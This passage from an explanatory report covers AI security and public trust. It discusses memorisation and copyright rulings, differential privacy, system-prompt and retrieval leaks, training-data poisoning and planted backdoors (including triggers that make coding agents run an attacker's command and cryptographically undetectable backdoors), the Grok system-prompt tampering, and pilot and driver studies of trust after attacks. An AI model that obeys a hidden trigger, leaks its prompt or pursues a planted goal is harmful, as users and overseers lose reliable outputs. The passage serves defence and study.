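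The Regional Court of Munich rejected this position on 11 November 2025, when it ruled for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for musicians, in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, got ChatGPT to reproduce large parts of them. The court held that storing the lyrics in the model's parameters, even as probabilities, was itself a reproduction. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, it also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs, and found that the EU's exception for text and data mining does not cover lasting copies inside a model.

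OpenAI has appealed. In Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), it says the court misunderstood how the models work. According to OpenAI, they learn statistical relationships and don't keep copies that someone can simply retrieve. The experiments on books make this hard to accept as a general claim, but they also contradict the opposite claim, that a model is a copy of everything it was trained on.

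In July 2026, the same Munich court ruled against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work imperfectly. Suno disagrees with the ruling and is considering an appeal, according to Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*.

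Courts elsewhere have reached different conclusions. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court found that the image model Stable Diffusion did not store its training data. In the United States, judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* (both 2025) held that training on books could be fair use, but neither set of authors had shown that the models reproduced much of their work. Stronger evidence of extraction might change the outcome of a later case. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues think such a case would be difficult to bring on behalf of all authors together, because memorisation varies so much from book to book.

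### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a trained model. A training procedure *M* has this property, with parameters *ε* and *δ*, if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. The second parameter, *δ*, is a small allowance for cases outside the main limit, and developers set it close to zero.

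When *δ* is zero, no membership test can produce a likelihood ratio above *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>. With *ε* = 1, the ratio is at most 2.72, so an observer who starts out 50% sure that a record was used can become at most 73% sure (2.72/3.72), and one who starts at 1% can reach only 2.7%. With *ε* = 3, the limit from a 50% start is 95%, the certainty in the doorstep example. With *ε* = 8, it is 99.97%, which is almost no protection. These limits hold regardless of how much the observer knows about the other records or how many questions they ask the model.

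Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns from each batch of *B* records:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Here *g*<sub>i</sub> is the gradient for record *i*, which shows how that record would change the weights. The procedure clips any gradient longer than *C* to that length. If *C* is 1, a message with an unusual door code and a gradient of length 40 counts no more than a message whose gradient has length 1. The procedure then adds random noise, whose size depends on *σ*, and uses the average to update the weights. If 1,000 messages push the weights in the same direction, their sum is far larger than the noise in that direction, so the model learns what they have in common, but a single message can't stand out in this way. Each update adds to the privacy loss, so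 the developer has to calculate the total *ε* over all of training.

Noise and clipping make the model less accurate, and developers usually compensate with much larger batches, which take more computation. Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025 with one billion parameters, was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its guarantee has an *ε* of 2 and a *δ* of about 10⁻¹⁰, so an observer who starts out 50% sure that an example was in the training data can become at most about 88% sure. Google detected no memorisation when it prompted the model with 50-token passages from the training data. But it said that models trained this way were about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

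VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person or fact. If the same door code appears in ten sequences, the effective *ε* for the code is 20 and the limit on the likelihood ratio rises to about 485 million. To protect each customer, a firm has to count all of that customer's messages as one record, which requires more noise for the same *ε*.

A newer attack combines extraction with poisoned training data. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) reports recovering a secret number from GPT-2 Small even after training with clipped and noisy gradients. This doesn't necessarily contradict the differential privacy guarantee, which is very weak when *ε* is large. A buyer should therefore ask what *ε* is and what counts as a record, as well as whether the supplier uses differential privacy.

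For the robot's classifier, privacy also conflicts with safety. Clipping and noise most affect what the model learns from rare examples, such as the child in the dinosaur costume. The firm might do better to get permission for its street photographs and blur faces and house numbers than to accept more missed pedestrians.

### Cheaper measures

Removing duplicates from the training data is probably the best first step. Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Deduplication doesn't help with a door code that appears only once, so the firm can also search its messages for codes, phone numbers and addresses and replace them with placeholders before training.

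An output filter compares the model's answers with protected text and blocks matches. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini often returned an empty answer and named the book it would have quoted. Such a filter needs a copy of the text it protects, which is practical for novels but risky for a list of door codes. It can also miss text with a few words changed. The firm could instead block every four-digit number, but then the assistant couldn't tell customers their order numbers.

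Unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen records after training, for instance when a customer asks the firm to delete their data. Retraining without those records is reliable but expensive. Cheaper methods adjust the weights until the model stops producing text from the records, but the model may still contain that text.

It is hard to check whether unlearning has removed text from a model. Liu and colleagues found that the original version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced up to 92% of a tested book. After Meta trained it to follow instructions, the figures for the tested books fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%, but fine-tuning on Murakami's novels raised them to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Meta was not using an unlearning method, but anyone testing one should check whether further training brings the text back.

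### Leaks of material supplied at run time

An assistant can also reveal text that was never in its training data. The firm gives its assistant a system prompt (instructions that customers don't see), and its software retrieves company documents to help answer questions. Both are part of the model's input, so it can copy them without having memorised anything. Differential privacy in training doesn't prevent this.

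Language models can easily copy text from their prompts. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages supplied in the prompt, it reproduced text it hadn't been trained on as often as training text. Developers can train a model to refuse requests to repeat its prompt, but the firm should assume that someone will eventually get the system prompt. OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, includes system prompt leakage in its 2025 list for language models. A leak does little harm if the prompt contains only instructions on tone and opening hours. The prompt shouldn't contain passwords or a code that opens every robot.

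Software should check a user's permissions before it passes retrieved documents to the model. For example, it should retrieve only the orders of the customer who has logged in, so that the assistant has no one else's address to reveal. If it searches all customers' orders and relies on the assistant to mention only the right ones, a persistent customer or a prompt injection may get the assistant to reveal another customer's address. Staff access needs the same limits, since an assistant that can search every company file might show a warehouse worker the salary list.

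Data given to a model at run time can later become training data. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe systems whose operators regularly fine-tune the model on data collected during use. If the delivery firm fine-tunes the model on its chat logs, an address that the software showed only to the right customer could enter the weights, which serve every customer and have no access controls.

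## How security breaches affect trust in AI outputs

The OECD and the NCSC link security to trust by combining two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a breach makes an AI product's outputs less reliable, and the second is that it makes people trust those outputs less. Even if both are true, people may lose more or less trust than the drop in reliability justifies.

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether that reliance is justified. One can change without the other. If an attacker secretly alters the delivery robot's classifier, the robot becomes less trustworthy, but customers trust it as much as before. A false newspaper report of such an attack would make customers trust the robot less, even though it works as well as ever.

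Researchers often treat it as obvious that security breaches reduce trust in AI, and the two papers cited here do not measure the effect. In *Know Your Model (KYM)*, Roszel, Norvill and colleagues (2021) write that manipulation of public AI systems has harmed people's perceptions of AI safety. Jiang and colleagues write that weakness against adversarial attacks can undermine public trust.

### Poisoned training data

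An attacker can poison a model's training data, making the model less reliable before anyone uses it. Often the aim is to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Developers of language models collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page.

Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest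 models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data, a share used in earlier research, would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests only when they came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

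These tests have important limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the pretraining backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. In one version, the trigger was ordinary text likely to occur on the target's machines. The largest model then issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1%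 for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest model's rate was 10.5%.

A single attempt would succeed less often than these figures suggest. The attackers also had about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, far more than in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But some attacks on the largest model still succeeded when Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

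Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. Without the trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

Training on clean data can deactivate a backdoor, but a developer can't assume that it has. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning by poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that teach a model to refuse. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time until they deactivated it with preference training on clean data, in which the model learns which of two answers people prefer. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of preference training, but their backdoor's success rate barely changed. The two experiments differ in when the attacker planted the backdoor and in what it did, so it isn't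 clear why only one survived.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoor can be practically impossible for a buyer to find, even with thorough testing. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor, then sells applicants a way to guarantee approval by making a tiny change to their details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

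One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message in a way that others can check but not forge. The company adds a component to the model that checks whether the last digits of an application's numbers contain a valid signature. If they do, the model gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves as before. If a random application had a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, a bank that tested a billion applications a second for a hundred years would have about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of finding one.

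This construction hides the backdoor only from people who test the model from outside. An engineer who reads the weights might notice the extra component. Goldwasser and colleagues also designed backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has the weights and the training data. The dishonest company runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. These stronger proofs cover two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and don't extend to the large networks in today's products. All the proofs rest on standard assumptions in cryptography, such as that nobody can efficiently forge a signature.

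The result also limits what a robustness test can show. In principle, a dishonest supplier could deliver a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though the supplier can turn any input into an adversarial example.

An attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model must learn from examples which inputs trigger the backdoor, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn this rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

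The defender needs access to the weights and enough examples of the trigger, which usually come from trial attacks or from investigating an incident. Kaneko's result can therefore help a firm work out what else triggers a backdoor it has already found, but it doesn't help the firm discover that a backdoor exists.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to weaken a backdoor without finding it. The buyer could demand a mathematical proof that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure, using random numbers that the supplier didn't choose. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training. The buyer could also add random noise to every input, as in randomised smoothing, to disrupt small hidden changes. But a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. A little more training is an unreliable defence because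 the signature backdoor can survive it.

### Changes to a product in use

Someone with access to a product can also alter its outputs without changing the model's weights. On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, instructing it to give a particular response on a political topic. In February, xAI had blamed an employee for a change that instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

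Users soon noticed the May change because the answers were so out of place. If someone had made Grok slightly more favourable to one company's products, users might not have noticed for months.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions, but they can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

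Digital signatures can protect a product against changes of this kind. Before release, the developer calculates a hash of each file (a short code that changes if the file changes) and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The delivery robot can then check the signature and hashes before it loads its classifier, and stay off if a file doesn't match. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released a tool for signing models in April 2025. The delivery firm should sign its system prompt, tool permissions and safety rules along with the weights, since changing any of them can affect what the product does.

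A valid signature shows only that the files are the ones the developer signed. If the model already had a backdoor when it was signed, the signature is still valid. In the attack on Amazon's coding assistant, an automatic process put the attacker's code into an official release, so a signature added at the end of that process would have been valid. Requiring two people to approve each signature makes it less likely that a developer will sign compromised files.

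Data provenance, a record of where each training document came from and what developers did to it, helps at the earlier stage. If the delivery firm learns that a website carried poisoned pages in March, it can use the record to find which of its models were trained on them. But provenance can't reveal that an innocent-looking document is poisoned, and checking a sample rarely will. If all the documents used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them. A random check of 10,000 would have a 1.6% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned documents.

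Roszel and colleagues want developers to record enough about each model's data and development to give it a unique identity. They cite a study in which developers found fact sheets about their models hard and time-consuming to complete, partly because they couldn't recall the details. Software that records these details during training would avoid that problem.

### What a suspected compromise does to reliability

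People who hear about a breach often don't know whether it affected the outputs. Suppose the delivery assistant's answers are right 98% of the time if the system is sound and 60% of the time if an attacker has compromised it. If the chance of compromise is *q*, the expected reliability is

$$R = 0.98\,(1-q) + 0.60\,q$$

At a 1% chance of compromise, expected reliability is 97.6%. If news of a break-in raises the chance to 30%, expected reliability falls to 86.6%. A customer should then expect 13.4% of answers to be wrong instead of 2.4%. The higher error rate applies to every answer, because the customer can't tell which ones the attacker affected.

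Even a much smaller suspicion can be reason enough to stop relying on the assistant. With the penalties used earlier for Chow's rule, a question should go to a person if the chance of error exceeds 5%. The assistant's chance of error reaches 5% when the chance of compromise is 7.9%. A customer who stops using it after the news is acting reasonably, even if it turns out that nobody had altered anything.

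The firm can limit the damage by finding out which answers the attacker could have affected. Suppose its logs show that the attacker could have reached only one server, which produced 10% of the answers. Expected reliability is still 86.6% for those answers but returns to 98% for the rest.

Checking a few answers also helps if the attack makes errors common. A compromised assistant with 60% accuracy would get 20 random questions right only about once in 27,000 tries. If staff check 20 answers and find no errors, an initial 30% chance of compromise falls to about 0.002%. A model with a backdoor would pass the same check as easily as a sound one, because it goes wrong only when the trigger is present. Its average accuracy could still be 98% even if someone had used the trigger to make a robot hit a person.

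### Breaches that leave outputs unchanged

The calculation above concerns breaches of integrity. A breach of confidentiality, such as a distillation campaign or the theft of a customer list, doesn't change the outputs. If a competitor copies the robot's classifier, the original still recognises pedestrians just as well. Customers whose addresses leaked have a good reason to stop giving the firm their data, but the leak alone doesn't make the assistant's arrival times less accurate.

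A leak can still give indirect reasons to doubt a model's outputs. An attacker can use a copied classifier to design a pattern that hides pedestrians from the original, and an intruder who could read the firm's files may also have been able to change them. After news of a leak, users should therefore consider compromise slightly more likely until the firm can show that the intruder could not have altered anything.

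### Experiments on trust after an attack

The most direct experiments on how people react to attacks put pilots and drivers in simulators. In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018), 22 pilots flew a simulated approach to Munich airport. For half of them, an attack on a radio beacon made a cockpit needle swing as if the aircraft had already passed the beacon. On flights without a warning, these pilots rated their trust in the system at 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.49 for pilots who were not attacked. Across the 20 pilots in the trust analysis, with and without warnings, the attack had a large effect, accounting for about a third of the variation in trust between pilots (partial eta squared = 0.325).

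The two groups were poorly matched, although Gontar and colleagues had assigned the pilots at random. The pilots under attack were on average ten years older and had about 6,000 flying hours, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the other group. Experienced pilots may simply trust an unfamiliar simulator less. Some of the distrust was also misplaced, because the attack affected a beacon on the ground and the aircraft's own equipment was working, though the pilots couldn't easily have known that.

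In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) studied what 30 airline pilots did and said when they encountered false signals in simulated flights. On one flight, an alarm wrongly warned that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. Afterwards, 29 of the 30 felt at least some distrust of the alarm, and 12 had switched it off. On another, signals from aircraft that didn't exist set off the collision-avoidance system. Twenty-six pilots reduced its alerts, typically after obeying four or five false instructions, and 11 of them switched it off completely.

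The pilots knew the study was about cyber-attacks, and no control group flew without attacks, but their actions are still informative. It is reasonable to distrust an alarm that keeps going off for no reason, and most of the pilots who switched it off were sure of their position. But they would also have lost its warning of a real hill. An attacker who can't cause a crash with false alarms may still lead the crew to switch off a protection they need later. The aviation news outlet AIN (2020) reports that the researchers and pilots cautioned against training that would teach crews to ignore or distrust alerts.

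In a study of automated driving, people's behaviour changed although their average trust ratings did not. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) showed drivers in a simulator a ransom demand that addressed them by name and claimed their data had been encrypted. The demand appeared on the dashboard screen. On another drive, the car's turn signals failed without any message. Neither problem affected the automated driving. Among the 37 people who completed the study, trust ratings didn't differ significantly between these drives and one without a failure.

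Nobody took the wheel on the drive without a failure, but nine people did after the ransom demand and six did after the turn-signal fault. The drivers had been doing a word puzzle while the car drove itself, and 24 went back to it after the ransom demand, compared with 32 after the turn-signal fault. The questionnaires were still useful, since drivers who took over reported less trust than those who didn't, but anyone who looked only at the average ratings would have concluded that the attack had no effect.

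One driver took over after the ransom demand and crashed within about four seconds. The automated system was driving normally, but taking over was sensible given what the driver knew, because someone who controls the screen might also control the steering. A single crash isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen, but it illustrates that losing trust in a sound system can also be dangerous.

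*The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) distinguishes short-term trust, which people form in their first interaction with a system, from long-term trust, which develops with use. The pilot and driver studies measured trust only during the session or soon after it, so they can't show whether a delivery firm's customers would still be wary a month after an attack. They also involved alarms and instruments, and people may react differently to a chatbot that gives fluent but wrong answers.

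### Losing and repairing trust after ordinary errors

There is much more research on accidental errors. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five experiments in which people chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's, and earned more if the forecasts they chose were accurate. People who had watched the algorithm at work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". In a follow-up published in 2018, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly.

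Apologies seem to repair trust only partly. In a 2023 experiment, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to do better. None fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, and denial was the least effective.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to attacks. An attack might reduce trust more than an ordinary error would, because people know that someone is trying to cause the next one, or less, because they blame the attacker instead of the product. Researchers could test this by showing all participants the same wrong answers and telling only some of them that an attacker was responsible. The pilot and driver studies did not make this comparison.

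### When people trust too much

People don't always become cautious after seeing a system fail. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people through a building and then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier.

People also take advice from machines they say they distrust. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, describes trust in automation as a psychological state that influences behaviour, but people rely on a system for other reasons too, such as being in a hurry or having no alternative. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of decisions about national security, 43% of respondents called AI dangerous and 36% called it sinister. How often people changed an answer after seeing an algorithm's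 advice didn't rise in a straight line with their stated trust. A survey of attitudes would therefore be a poor guide to how many people would follow a compromised system.

There is little evidence that can show whether the security incidents of 2026 changed the public's trust in AI products. Surveys could show this if pollsters asked comparable people the same questions shortly before and after an incident, and asked whether they had heard of it. Otherwise a fall in trust might be due to something else in the news, such as job losses. Usage figures would be a useful second measure, but an office worker may distrust an assistant and still use it every day because the employer has bought it.

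When a backdoor is hidden, too much trust is a greater danger than too little, because nothing has happened to make users suspicious. The delivery firm therefore can't rely on its customers to notice a problem and stop using the assistant.

### Whether disclosure restores trust

Gontar and colleagues also tested the effect of a warning. On one of their two experimental flights, an air traffic controller told the pilots that their aircraft might be under a cyber-attack. The warning was true for half of the pilots and a false alarm for the others. The table shows the pilots' average self-rated workload and how many of the 21 pilots with usable flight data turned at the wrong point.

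| Situation | Workload (0 to 100) | Pilots who turned at the wrong point |
|---|---|---|
| Attack without a warning | 49 | 6 of 10 |
| Attack with a warning | 42 | 3 of 10 |
| No attack and no warning | 24 | 0 of 11 |
| No attack but a false warning | 37 | 3 of 11 |

A true warning seems to have helped and a false one seems to have done harm, but with so few pilots, the effect on wrong turns could be due to chance. The warning made no significant difference to trust. The warning was also deliberately vague, and the controller allowed no questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a more informative warning would achieve.

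Research on company crises gives some reason to disclose a breach early. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found in 2005 that people rated an organisation as more credible if it revealed a crisis itself than if they learned of it from someone else. However, trusting an organisation is different from trusting the outputs of its AI product. A customer may believe a delivery firm was honest about a breach and still doubt its AI assistant's parcel updates.

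Whether a breach notice helps customers judge the outputs probably depends on its details. If the firm says only that it has had "a security incident", customers have reason to suspect every answer. A better notice would include the versions, dates and functions affected, and whether the intruder could change anything or only read it. In the example with one compromised server, this information would let customers keep relying on 90% of the answers. Customers also need a reason to believe the notice, since a firm with something to hide would offer the same reassurance. Signed logs or a report from an outside investigator would be better evidence than the firm's word.

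Announcing every suspected breach would be a mistake, because people learn to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms. But a firm shouldn't base its decision to disclose a confirmed breach on how the news will affect customers' trust. If a door code has leaked, the customer needs to know in order to change it, even if the firm loses that customer as a result.
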